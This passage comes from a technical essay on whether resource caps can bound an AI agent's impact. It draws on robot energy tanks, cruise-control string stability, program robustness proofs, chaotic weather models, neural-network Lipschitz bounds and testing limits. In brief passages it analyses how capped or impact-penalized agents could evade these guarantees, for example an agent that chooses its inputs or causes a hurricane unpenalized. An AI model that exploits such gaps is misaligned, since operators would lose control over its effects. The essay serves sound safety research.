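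Califano and colleagues warn that roboticists often confuse passivity with safety. The passivity inequality limits how much energy can leave the robot, but not how quickly, so a tank holding 100 joules could empty in a tenth of a second and injure someone.

Filling the tank generously makes this worse. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot with a very full tank meets the formal definition of passivity but can still be unstable for all practical purposes, because the tank has no influence on the robot until it runs low. They recommend estimating the task energy, the least that the task requires, and starting with only slightly more. If the tank then empties early, the operator learns that something has gone wrong. In simulations, they used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to find a way of doing the task and estimate its energy at the same time.

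Califano and colleagues show that redefining the tank's energy, as some engineers have tried, does not avoid the cut-off. The energy is usually ½x², where x is the tank's internal variable, and the equations break down when x reaches zero. The alternative is eˣ, which is above zero for every finite x. In their example, a constant force of 1 newton acts on a 1 kg mass and the tank starts with 1 joule. The tank empties after about 1.4 seconds with either formula, because eˣ only moves the point of zero energy from x = 0 to minus infinity. Similarly, measuring impact by arctan(x) would make an explosion look small without making it less destructive.

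A better remedy is to limit the rate of flow as well as the total. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, did this for a robot arm that had to find its way out of a maze by touching the walls. They used reinforcement learning to train policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and compared four arrangements:

| Energy limits in training | Filter on the policy's commands | Guaranteed passive? |
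|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

The policy trained without energy limits completed the task well in training but easily broke the limits once deployed. Including the limits in training made the robot use energy more sparingly but didn't guarantee that it would stay within them. Only the filter, which calculates the energy and changes the policy's commands when necessary, provided that guarantee. The filter alone can disrupt the task, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining it with training that includes the limits. They tested the policies in simulation and on a real robot. Their result is direct evidence for enforcing a cap outside the agent, since training alone was not enough.

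Passivity also guarantees less when the environment is active, meaning that it supplies energy of its own, as people and other powered machines do. Groothuis et al. and Zanella et al. agree that the robot must then absorb enough of that energy as well as remain passive. Its designers must therefore estimate how much energy will arrive, so the guarantee again depends on an assumption about the environment.

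In *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation*, Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital robot that pushes a rack of test tubes along a table. If a nurse holds the rack back, it falls behind schedule, and a controller designed to correct such errors pushes harder and harder. Their energy tank changes the controller's target speed so that the force cannot keep building up. The researchers tested it on two real robots while people interfered with the motion.

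Some tasks, such as walking, need a continuous supply of energy and can't run on a fixed budget, so the supervising program must keep refilling the tank. The total budget is the sum of all the refills, so the guarantee depends on the rule for granting them. Califano and colleagues say that engineers have to work out these rules case by case. They also ask why anyone should add a tank to a controller that is already safe for other reasons.

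#### Enforcing an injury limit

The most specific energy limits for robots that work beside people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. It lists the largest permissible contact force and pressure for each region of the body, based on the thresholds at which people feel pain. As Benzi and colleagues explain, the specification treats a body part as a spring of stiffness k, so a force limit f gives an energy limit of

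E = f² ÷ (2k)

With an illustrative force limit of 200 newtons and stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the robot may transfer at most 0.4 joules.

The specification converts this energy into a speed limit. It assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into the body part, and combines the masses of the robot and the body part into a single mass μ, where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body part). With 10 kg for the robot and 2.5 kg for the body part, μ is 2 kg. Setting ½ × 2 × v² equal to 0.4 gives a maximum speed of about 0.63 metres per second.

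Benzi and colleagues object that this makes robots slower than they need to be. Few real collisions transfer all the energy, and the specification estimates the robot's mass without considering its posture or the direction of impact. They propose enforcing the energy limit directly. The software fills the tank so that the robot's kinetic energy can't exceed the limit for whichever body part is nearest at the time, and before each step it scales down any force that would take the tank below its reserve.

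The tank can't account for energy it did not supply, so the robot's kinetic energy can rise above the limit if someone pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Benzi and colleagues add a simulated brake that removes the excess. They tested the whole design only in simulation.

Here the impact measure is close to the harm people care about, because the limit is based on what hurts. But it covers only the energy of the blow. The robot could start an industrial press without exceeding its limit of 0.4 joules, because pressing its button takes only a few hundredths of a joule.

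### Lines of cars

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. When the first car in a line slows down briefly, each car behind reacts to the one in front, and the disturbance travels back along the line. The line is string stable if the disturbance shrinks as it travels, and string unstable if it grows. In an unstable line, light braking at the front can lead to a traffic jam further back with no visible cause.

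The cars form a chain, so their gains multiply. If each car's drop in speed is 1.1 times that of the car ahead, the drop is 6.7 times the original after 20 cars and 117 times the original after 50. With a gain of 0.9, the drop after 20 cars is about an eighth of the original.

String stability bounds the gain of a line of cars, however long the line is. Testing one car by itself does not show whether a line has this property. If each car always settles back to a steady speed after a disturbance, the line has some finite gain, but without string stability that gain can grow with every car that joins.

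Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most of the tests, one car drove a set pattern of speeds and a second followed it under adaptive cruise control, while satellite receivers recorded where both cars were and how fast they were going. The researchers then fitted an equation to each car's behaviour:

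acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the car's speed times a time gap h, which the driver can set. The equation also allows for a sensor delay of up to a second. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest time gap.

We can see from the equation how far they were from stability. If we ignore the delay, a regular slowing and speeding up never grows from one car to the next, whatever its rhythm, if and only if

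k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

The 14 sets of fitted values give results between about 0.3 and 0.9. A longer time gap or a stronger reaction to differences in speed would raise the result. When the delay is included, the gain depends on the frequency of the disturbance. For a full-size sedan at its shortest time gap, the fitted values imply a gain of up to 1.28 per car when the car ahead slows down and speeds up about once every 35 seconds.

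Gunter and colleagues then put seven of these sedans in a line behind an eighth car, which slowed quickly from 50 miles per hour to 44. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it, so the drop in speed grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car, from 6 miles per hour at the lead car to 25 at the last. The last car's speed fell below 25 miles per hour, the minimum for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver.

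If an agent had been driving the first car, a cap of 6 miles per hour on its changes in speed would have looked reasonable, but it would have allowed a disturbance four times as large seven cars back.

A simulation based on the two-car tests predicted that the last car would slow only to just under 34 miles per hour. It actually slowed further, so the fitted equation had underestimated the amplification, even though it came from measurements of the same type of car. Anyone who had used the equation to set a cap would have set it too high.

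This longer test used only the sedan, so the findings for the other six models depend on the fitted equations. These models varied widely in simulation. With one mid-size sport utility vehicle at its shortest setting, lines of more than four cars slowed so much that the cruise control switched off, whereas a hybrid hatchback kept going in lines of up to 15. Gunter and colleagues also caution that the systems might amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, a comparison they did not test.

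Earlier tests had similar results. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) reports that an electric luxury sedan was string unstable, and quotes a 2003 study of three cars that found "substantial overshoots" in speed and distance. All of these results are for cars from 2018 or earlier, and manufacturers may have changed their software since then.

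Engineers know how to design for string stability. Cars set to keep a fixed distance amplify disturbances, but a rule based on a time gap can prevent this if its settings are right, and radio links between the cars allow them to follow more closely. New designs continue to appear, such as *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026). But the bound depends on the whole line of cars, and no manufacturer can guarantee how the other cars and drivers on a public road will respond.

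### Computer programs

Some programs have such a bound, although their branches make it seem much less likely. An instruction such as "if the balance is below zero, close the account" can turn a difference of one cent into a completely different result. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows that many standard programs are still continuous and that some have Lipschitz constants, and it presents a tool that can prove this.

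Sorting a list is a simple example. If every number in the list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1, even if some items trade places.

Whether a route planner has such a bound depends on which output is measured. Suppose the shortest route between two towns is 10 km long and another is 10.1 km. If roadworks add 0.2 km to the first, the second becomes shorter, so the recommended route may change completely while its length rises by only 0.1 km. In general, if there are N roads and each changes in length by at most d, the shortest distance changes by at most N × d. The route itself has no Lipschitz constant. The bound on distance is useful to drivers, but it doesn't limit how much traffic changes for people who live along the second route.

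| Task | What changes | What we measure | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The numbers in the list | The sorted list | 1 |
| Shortest route | Road lengths (N roads) | Distance | N |
| Shortest route | Road lengths | The route itself | None |
| Choosing what to buy | The value of each of N items | Total value obtained | N |
| Choosing what to buy | The budget | Total value obtained | None |

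The last two rows come from the knapsack problem, in which someone with a fixed budget picks the most valuable combination of items. Suppose the only item for sale costs 10 dollars and is worth 1,000 dollars to the buyer. With 9.99 dollars the buyer gets nothing, and with one more cent the buyer gets the full 1,000 dollars of value. An agent with a spending cap faces this problem whenever it shops, so the value it can obtain may jump when the operator raises the cap slightly.

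#### Proving that a program has no jumps

Chaudhuri and colleagues' tool examines the program's text instead of running it on examples. At each branch, it checks whether the two alternatives give the same output at the point where the program switches between them. For example, a program might return x/2 if x is above 2, and −5x + 11 otherwise. Both formulas give 1 at x = 2, so the output does not jump there.

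For a loop, which repeats the same instructions, the tool tries to show that each pass is continuous and that a small change in the data can't add or remove a pass that affects the result. This is too strict for some programs. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, handles one place on the map in each pass. When two places are equally far away, a tiny change in the data can reverse the order in which the algorithm handles them, so the result of a single pass may change abruptly even though the final distances don't. The tool then treats the tied passes as a group, and the programmer sometimes has to mark the groups by hand.

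Continuity alone does not limit the gain, so *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) calls a program robust only if it has a Lipschitz constant K. This constant may depend on the size of the input, such as the length of a list, but not on the values in it. To find K, the paper's tool bounds the slope along every path through the program. In the example with two formulas, the slopes are ½ and −5, so K is 5.

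The researchers tried the tool on 13 standard algorithms, all of them continuous. It proved continuity for 11 and found the best possible Lipschitz constant for 9 of those. For the Bellman–Ford algorithm, another shortest-route method, it gave N² instead of N, so on a map with 1,000 roads the bound is a thousand times too large. For the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a third shortest-route method, the constant grew exponentially with N³, which makes it useless even for a small map. The tool never certifies a false bound, but it can fail to find a true one or find one too loose to use.

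The proofs also assume a small programming language with only basic instructions, infinitely precise numbers and programs that always finish. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and see their method as a way to identify parts that are. In *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010), they had suggested using it for programs that work with slightly inaccurate data, such as controllers that read unreliable sensors.

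An AI agent that works on a computer instead issues commands, which behave like the 64-bit key. A command that lists files may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes them.

The proofs can help if the operator restricts the agent to data that feed into a program with a known bound. For example, an agent might be allowed to correct the road lengths in a route planner, with the total size of its corrections capped at B kilometres. A shortest route uses each road at most once, so no distance the planner reports could change by more than B. For distances, the cap would be a guarantee with a gain of 1. But a correction of a few metres could still send all the traffic down a different street.

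## How large is the bound when the environment's laws are known?

An environment such as the weather keeps changing after an agent acts, so a deviation from the baseline can grow or fade over time. If we know the environment's laws of motion, we can calculate how fast the deviation could grow and use that rate to convert a cap on the agent's resources into a limit on its impact at any chosen date.

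### Deriving the bound

In worlds of the form dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f has Lipschitz constant L, the Grönwall estimate limits the deviation after time T to B × e^(LT). To derive it, let g(t) be the gap between the course with the agent and the baseline. The input adds at most |u| per unit of time to the gap, and the laws of motion add at most L times its size, so

dg/dt ≤ Lg + |u|

To separate the two effects, multiply g by e^(−Lt), which shrinks exactly as fast as the laws can make the gap grow. The product increases at a rate of at most e^(−Lt)|u|. Adding up these increases from time 0 to time T, and then multiplying by e^(LT), gives

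g(T) ≤ ∫ e^(L(T−s)) |u(s)| ds ≤ B × e^(LT)

Early inputs count for more in the integral because a push at time s has T − s left to grow. In the world dx/dt = Lx + u, an agent can get arbitrarily close to the bound by using its whole budget in a short enough burst at the start, so no smaller bound holds for every world with the same L.

The Grönwall estimate may, however, be far too high for a particular world. L measures how strongly the laws respond to a gap, not whether they widen or narrow it. Both dx/dt = x + u and dx/dt = −x + u have L = 1. In the second world every gap shrinks, so the deviation never exceeds B, but after 30 units of time the estimate allows it to reach about B × 10¹³.

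A world is contracting if its laws shrink every gap at some minimum rate c. The inequality then becomes dg/dt ≤ −cg + |u|, and the same steps give

g(T) ≤ ∫ e^(−c(T−s)) |u(s)| ds ≤ B

The cap now gives a guarantee with a gain of 1 that holds for all time. A greenhouse that leaks heat behaves roughly like this, because the warmth from last week's heating has already escaped.

Suppose the temperature in each of two worlds always stays within a 40-degree range. In one, gaps double every two days (L is about 0.35 per day), and in the other they halve every two days. The agent spends its whole budget at the start, which shifts the temperature by 0.001 degrees.

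| Days later | Gap if it doubles every 2 days | Gap if it halves every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 degrees | 0.00003 degrees |
| 20 | 1.0 degrees | 0.000001 degrees |
| 30 | 33 degrees | 0.00000003 degrees |
| 90 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ degrees by the formula, 40 at most in fact | Practically zero |

In the doubling world, the disturbance grows by a factor of about 33,000 in 30 days and, according to the formula, 3.5 × 10¹³ in 90. The bound reaches 40 degrees after about 31 days and is vacuous from then on. Each halving of the budget delays that date by two days, so cutting the budget to a thousandth delays it by only 20 days. In the contracting world, even if the agent waited until day 90 to spend its budget, the gap would be only 0.001 degrees.

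### When smaller disturbances grow faster

In the doubling world, gaps of every size grow at the same rate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is not true of the atmosphere. Selz and Craig explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) that he used a simplified model of turbulence to show that errors in small features spread quickly to larger ones. Even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks, however small the initial error.

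A sum with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an error in features 1,000 km across takes 5 days to disrupt the largest patterns. An error in features half that size first has to spread to the 1,000 km features, but small eddies turn over faster, so this takes only 63 per cent as long, or 3.15 days. The next halving adds 1.98 days, and so on. The total is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

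An error in the tiniest features therefore still reaches the largest patterns within 13.5 days. After that, ω(B) does not shrink to zero as B does, so the environment fails even continuity at zero, and f has no Lipschitz constant.

Real air is viscous, which smooths out the smallest eddies, so some finite L may exist. But L would have to cover the fastest growth anywhere in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig ran five forecasts with ICON, a physics-based weather model, with grid points 2.5 km apart. The forecasts' starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the present uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In 12 hours the variance of the winds across the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold, so typical differences in wind speed grew about 300-fold. After two days the growth had slowed to one doubling a day. A Grönwall estimate has to use the early rate of 300-fold every 12 hours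 throughout, which gives a factor of about 10⁷⁰ over two weeks.

Selz and Craig also looked for the two-week limit directly. Using coarser grids, they ran forecasts with starting differences ranging from the full present uncertainty down to a thousandth of it, and measured how long the forecasts took to drift a set distance apart. Shrinking the differences lengthened this time by less and less, until it levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. If the atmosphere behaves like ICON, a tighter cap on how much an agent disturbs the air can't delay the effect on the weather much beyond that.

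Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, so the evidence for the limit comes from theory and simulation. All of these runs also started on 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig chose because strong storms were forming over North America. The fast early growth happens mainly in storm clouds, although the simulations covered the whole globe, including calmer regions.

#### Evidence for a longer limit

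Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the limit. They used the weather that followed each starting time to search for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts from GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, the search cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In 61 of these cases, which they optimised over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33.

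They argue that no such starting conditions should exist if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. They also trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early model whose errors doubled every five days. Lorenz made his argument three years later.

The search may have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes instead of finding the true state of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They conclude that the search did some of both. The evidence for a real improvement is that the corrections formed coherent patterns, such as a stronger circulation of air in the tropics, and that the method worked about as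 well on a second set of historical data.

A resource cap's bound, though, depends on how quickly two nearly identical atmospheres drift apart, and the existence of a good starting point doesn't establish that rate. Vonich and Hakim tested this separately by running GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states. From the third day, the differences doubled about once a day until they could grow no further. At that rate, a disturbance could grow a billionfold in 30 days. So even if they are right that the two-week limit is too short, a useful bound on an agent's effect on the weather would last weeks, or perhaps a few months for an extremely small push.

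### A learned model can be smoother than the world

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are learned world models. They predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They forecast about as well as the best physics-based models, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Someone trying to prove a guarantee about a complicated environment might well use such a model, but a bound proved for the model applies to the world only if the model amplifies disturbances at least as much as the world does.

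Current AI weather models do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. In an earlier test, Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave Pangu-Weather tiny differences in starting conditions. After three days, the variance among its forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON, a physics-based model. With starting differences of a realistic size, Pangu-Weather's errors grew much as ICON's did, so ordinary forecasts would not have revealed the fault.

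In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models, and none reproduced the growth in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny differences grew no faster than large ones, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others showed fast early growth, but it came from rounding errors in graphics processors and was unrelated to storms, so a check that looked only for rapid growth would have wrongly passed them. When two of these models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, ran on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared.

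Newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physics-based system. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should. But in one, a version of NeuralGCM, differences at the 400 km scale started more than ten times too small and never grew to the expected level. In the other three, differences at that scale started near their maximum, so these models gave no evidence about growth there. The test also used the same June date as Selz and Craig.

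#### Why accurate models miss the growth

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the fault to coarse-graining, the removal of small or fast-changing details from the training data. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones small-scale processes. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design and varied only the data. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned an error-growth rate about 8 times too small. Training on every variable at every time step produced roughly the right rate, but forecasts of the slow variables were about 7 times worse.

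Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It consists of four networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but does not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. Small errors do grow rapidly in the 1-hour network, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this growth is the real effect, because the 1-hour network also generates too much small-scale variation.

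Selz and Craig instead suspect that the historical records contain errors far larger than the tiny differences in the test, so a network trained on those records can't learn how such small differences grow. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same fault in networks trained on simulated worlds, whose records contain no such errors. That favours coarse-graining as the cause, at least in those worlds.

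A developer who picks the world model with the best forecasts may therefore pick one that badly understates amplification. Suppose gaps double every 2 days in the real world but every 16 days in the model, because the model's growth rate is 8 times too small. After 30 days, a disturbance has grown by a factor of 3.7 in the model and 33,000 in the world. A cap derived from the model would be thousands of times too high, even if the proof were flawless.

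To apply a bound to the world, someone must also limit the model's error. Let ε be the most by which the model's rate of change can differ from the world's, in any state that either course might reach. The error can affect both the baseline and the course with the agent, so the Grönwall argument gives

g(T) ≤ B × e^(LT) + 2ε × (e^(LT) − 1)/L

where L is now the model's Lipschitz constant. The second term does not depend on the budget, so no cap can reduce it. If the model's gaps double every two days and ε is 0.01 degrees per day, this term is 0.17 degrees after 4 days and about 1,900 degrees after 30. A good average record of forecasts does not establish ε either, because the limit has to hold in unusual states that a capable agent might bring about.

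### Finding the Lipschitz constant of a neural network

A neural network transforms its input in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and then applies a simple function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

ReLU never widens the difference between two inputs, and a matrix stretches it by at most a factor called the matrix's norm, which is easy to calculate. Multiplying the norms of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This works for very large networks, but the bound can be much too high. Consider a small network that calculates

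ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which equals |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two matrices each have a norm of √2, and the product is 2. The product is too high because it treats both ReLU units as active together, when in fact one is always zero. If ten of these networks run one after another, the true constant is still 1 but the product is 1,024.

We could find the exact constant by checking every pattern of active and inactive units, because the network is linear within each pattern and its steepest slope there is easy to find. But 100 units have about 10³⁰ patterns. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. This means that no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Virmaux and Scaman consider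 upper bounds the most valuable approximation, because an upper bound still ensures that a small change in the input has a small effect.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. Under the same conjecture, no fast method can guarantee an answer within even a factor of a million for every such network. Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent. For two-layer networks, the paper shows under a stronger conjecture that the computing time must grow roughly as the network's size raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs.

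These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be easier. A method can tighten the bound by working out which units can be active together, but that takes more computation. The weather models are also large, with 37 million adjustable numbers in GraphCast and 1.3 billion in Aurora. The weather studies measured error growth by running the models from slightly different starting points. Such runs can show that amplification reaches a certain level, but they can't prove that it never goes higher.

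A world model also has to run many times to predict far ahead, so any looseness in the bound for a single step compounds. GraphCast predicts 6 hours at a time, so it needs 120 steps to cover 30 days. Suppose gaps really grow by at most about 9 per cent per step, which is one doubling every two days. If the certified limit is 20 per cent per step, the bound on growth over 30 days is a factor of about 3 billion instead of 33,000. If the bound on the growth factor for a single step is twice the true value, the 30-day bound is too high by a factor of about 10³⁶.

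Developers can avoid much of this calculation by keeping the norm of every matrix at or below 1 during training. The network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 over any number of steps. But such a network cannot represent an environment in which gaps grow, so if the real environment is chaotic, the model is wrong, and the certificate is easy to obtain only because of that error.

### Does chaotic divergence count as impact?

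If any small act changes the weather within weeks, the problem may be with the impact measure. Nobody would blame a delivery robot for a storm that happened because its wheels stirred the air a month earlier.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that such effects should count as low impact. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. The effect is large, but many other small things could have changed the result of such a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for changes that someone could have predicted.

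AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises the opposite problem in *Low impact*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Every act has at least a slight effect on every particle that a signal from it can eventually reach. In a chaotic system, these effects grow until a measure of impact based on particle positions reaches its maximum whatever the agent does. An agent penalized for impact then has no reason to avoid deliberately causing a hurricane, since the air would have ended up somewhere different anyway.

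This objection also applies to guarantees based on a resource cap. If ω(B) equals the natural range for every budget above zero, no such cap is safer than another. Yudkowsky's related worry, that an agent might build a weather-control system to keep its later actions from disturbing the weather, applies only to agents penalized for their impact, because a cap doesn't reward the agent for reducing its impact.

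#### Measuring coarse quantities

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match to a chosen precision, even if individual particles are in different positions.

Measuring coarser quantities does not by itself remove chaos. By Lorenz's argument, small disturbances eventually change even the largest weather patterns, so the average air pressure over a whole continent on a given day would still differ from the baseline. Averaging over time works better, because a disturbance can change which days are rainy this year while leaving the average rainfall over thirty years almost unchanged. But averaging also hides harm, since one disastrous flood barely affects that average. It also may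 not remove the effects of chance events with lasting consequences, such as a close election that decides who governs.

#### Measuring probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein also compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. They ask how likely each combination of quantities is if the AI is switched on and if it is not.

This removes the exponential growth. Any event on day 90, such as a storm in Dhaka, happens if and only if the world on day 0 was in one of the states that lead to it, so the event's probability equals the probability of that set of states. If the agent acts only on day 0, and its action changes the probability of every set of states by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of any later event also changes by at most 1 point.

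In the doubling world, suppose we know the starting temperature only to within an interval of 0.1 degrees, with every value in it equally likely. A push of 0.001 degrees moves this interval by a hundredth of its width. The push therefore never changes the probability of any event by more than 1 percentage point, although the temperature may end up 40 degrees from the baseline. The bound is proportional to the push and does not grow with time.

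The guarantee depends on what the agent knows. If the agent can measure the temperature to within 0.001 degrees, the same push moves the interval by its full width, and some later events may go from impossible to certain. An agent that keeps measuring and pushing can also choose when to push. Likewise, in the election, an AI that picked the apricots at random barely changed the odds, but one that knew whose vote would decide the result, and how breakfast would affect that vote, could have chosen the winner. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure uses the AI's own best estimates, so it would count deliberately choosing the winner or causing the hurricane as a large impact. But to guarantee this kind of bound, an operator has to know how well the agent can predict, which the worst-case response ω(B) did not require.

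Yudkowsky objects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with someone's knowledge of it. He asks whether it would be acceptable to release poison so long as nobody knows who will be hurt. If a poison will kill 100 random people in a city of a million, each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so a measure that tracks each person separately barely changes. But the city's total deaths, which might normally be about 20 a day, would clearly rise. A measure based on probabilities can therefore meet this objection if the quantities it tracks include the right total.

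The measured impact also depends on how the measure combines the probabilities. One formula that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest takes the largest change in the probability of any single combination of quantities, though they say softer versions could work too. If the world without the AI is equally likely to end up in any of a billion combinations, and the world with it in any of a billion others, no probability changes by more than a billionth. The measured impact is then almost zero, even though the two sets of futures don't overlap. Adding up all the changes would reveal the difference, but if the combinations are fine enough to record harmless details, the sum can also reach its maximum for a harmless agent, which is Yudkowsky's original problem.

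Someone therefore has to choose quantities coarse enough not to change when air is stirred, but detailed enough to change when a city is poisoned. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a long and varied enough list will make the exact choice unimportant. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can say which quantities matter without relying on human values.

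## Can testing establish a bound when the laws are unknown?

In many environments where an AI agent might work, such as a company's software or an online shop, nobody can write down the laws that govern how the environment responds. An operator could instead test many inputs, record the largest gain and set the cap accordingly. But however many inputs the operator tests, an untested one may produce a far larger gain.

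### A spike between the tests

Suppose an engineer tests the greenhouse heater at every whole number of kWh from 1 to 10, and each test shows a gain of 0.5 degrees per kWh. These results fit a world in which each kWh always adds half a degree. They fit equally well a world that follows this rule except between 4.4 and 4.6 kWh, where the temperature rises by up to a further 1,000 degrees, peaking at 4.5 kWh. The gain at that peak is about 223 degrees per kWh.

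The same construction shows that no finite set of tests can establish a bound. Suppose someone claims, after testing, that the gain never exceeds K. Because there are only finitely many test inputs, any untested input that uses a positive amount c of the resource lies some positive distance r from the nearest one. A second environment could have the same response plus a spike that is taller than K × c at the untested input and falls to zero before distance r. It would give the same result in every test, but its gain at that input would be above K.

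The largest observed gain is therefore only a lower limit on the true worst case. An upper limit requires an added assumption that excludes such spikes. Assuming continuity isn't enough, because a continuous function can still have steep spikes.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either, as Sharf (2020) proves in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain*. In an environment that never responds to anything, any testing strategy runs some list of N tests and gets zero each time. Sharf constructs a second environment whose response to each input is L times the distance to the nearest input on that list. It also gives zero in all N tests, so the strategy would choose the same tests and reach the same conclusion, even though it responds to other inputs. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no fixed number of tests can give a close upper estimate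 of the gain for every environment that has some Lipschitz constant.

The exception is an environment with few enough possible inputs to test them all. A computer program accepts only finitely many inputs of a given length, but the number is usually enormous. Trying every key for a gate with a 64-bit lock would take 585 years at a billion tests per second.

### How many tests would be enough?

If we know a Lipschitz constant L, each test also limits the response to nearby inputs, so enough tests can cover the whole range. But the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of things the agent can vary. Suppose the agent sets ten dials, each between 0 and 1. Dividing each dial's range into steps of 0.1 and testing the centre of every cell in the resulting grid takes 10¹⁰ tests, or 317 years at one per second. Some settings would still be about 0.16 away from the nearest test,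 so the response there could exceed the measured one by about 0.16 × L. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of tests by 1,024. If the agent acts repeatedly, each action adds more dials.

Sharf shows that choosing the tests more cleverly does not, in general, avoid this growth. The number of tests needed is at least the number of balls required to cover all the inputs, where each ball's radius is the tolerated error divided by L and distances are measured relative to the size of the inputs. For a small error, estimating the gain takes roughly as many tests as learning the system's entire response.

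Some environments are cheaper to test than others. The worst-case response ω(B) is the maximum of an unknown function over all permitted inputs, and Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied how many evaluations it takes to find such a maximum and certify it to within ε. For a Lipschitz function f of d variables, they show under a weak assumption that the number is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d

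Inputs whose response is far below the maximum add little to this integral. With ten dials, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the integral is about 165 if almost every setting responds 0.5 below the maximum, and 10¹⁰ if all settings respond equally. An environment that responds equally mildly to everything would suit an operator well, but it takes the most testing to certify.

Random testing seems to avoid this problem, because its statistics don't depend on the number of dials. If a fraction p of inputs cause a large response, n random tests all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests, this probability is 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. So after 10,000 tests without a large response, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 inputs cause one.

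This limit is useful for estimating the risk of accidents. If an agent took 50 actions that resembled random draws from the same source as the tests, its chance of causing a large response would be at most about 1.5 per cent. But the limit doesn't apply to an agent that chooses its inputs, such as one that has found the key to the gate.

### Estimating the steepest slope

Some methods try to estimate a Lipschitz constant from samples instead of assuming one. Any two tests give a slope, and the steepest observed slope is a lower limit on the constant. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that data can't give an upper limit unless someone samples every input, because the constant is the supremum over all of them. Despite the paper's title, Keslin constructs a lower confidence bound, which approaches the true constant as the number of tests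 grows but may be far too low after any finite number. Keslin suggests relaxing the confidence level so that the estimate is more often too high, but the proof gives no minimum for how often that happens.

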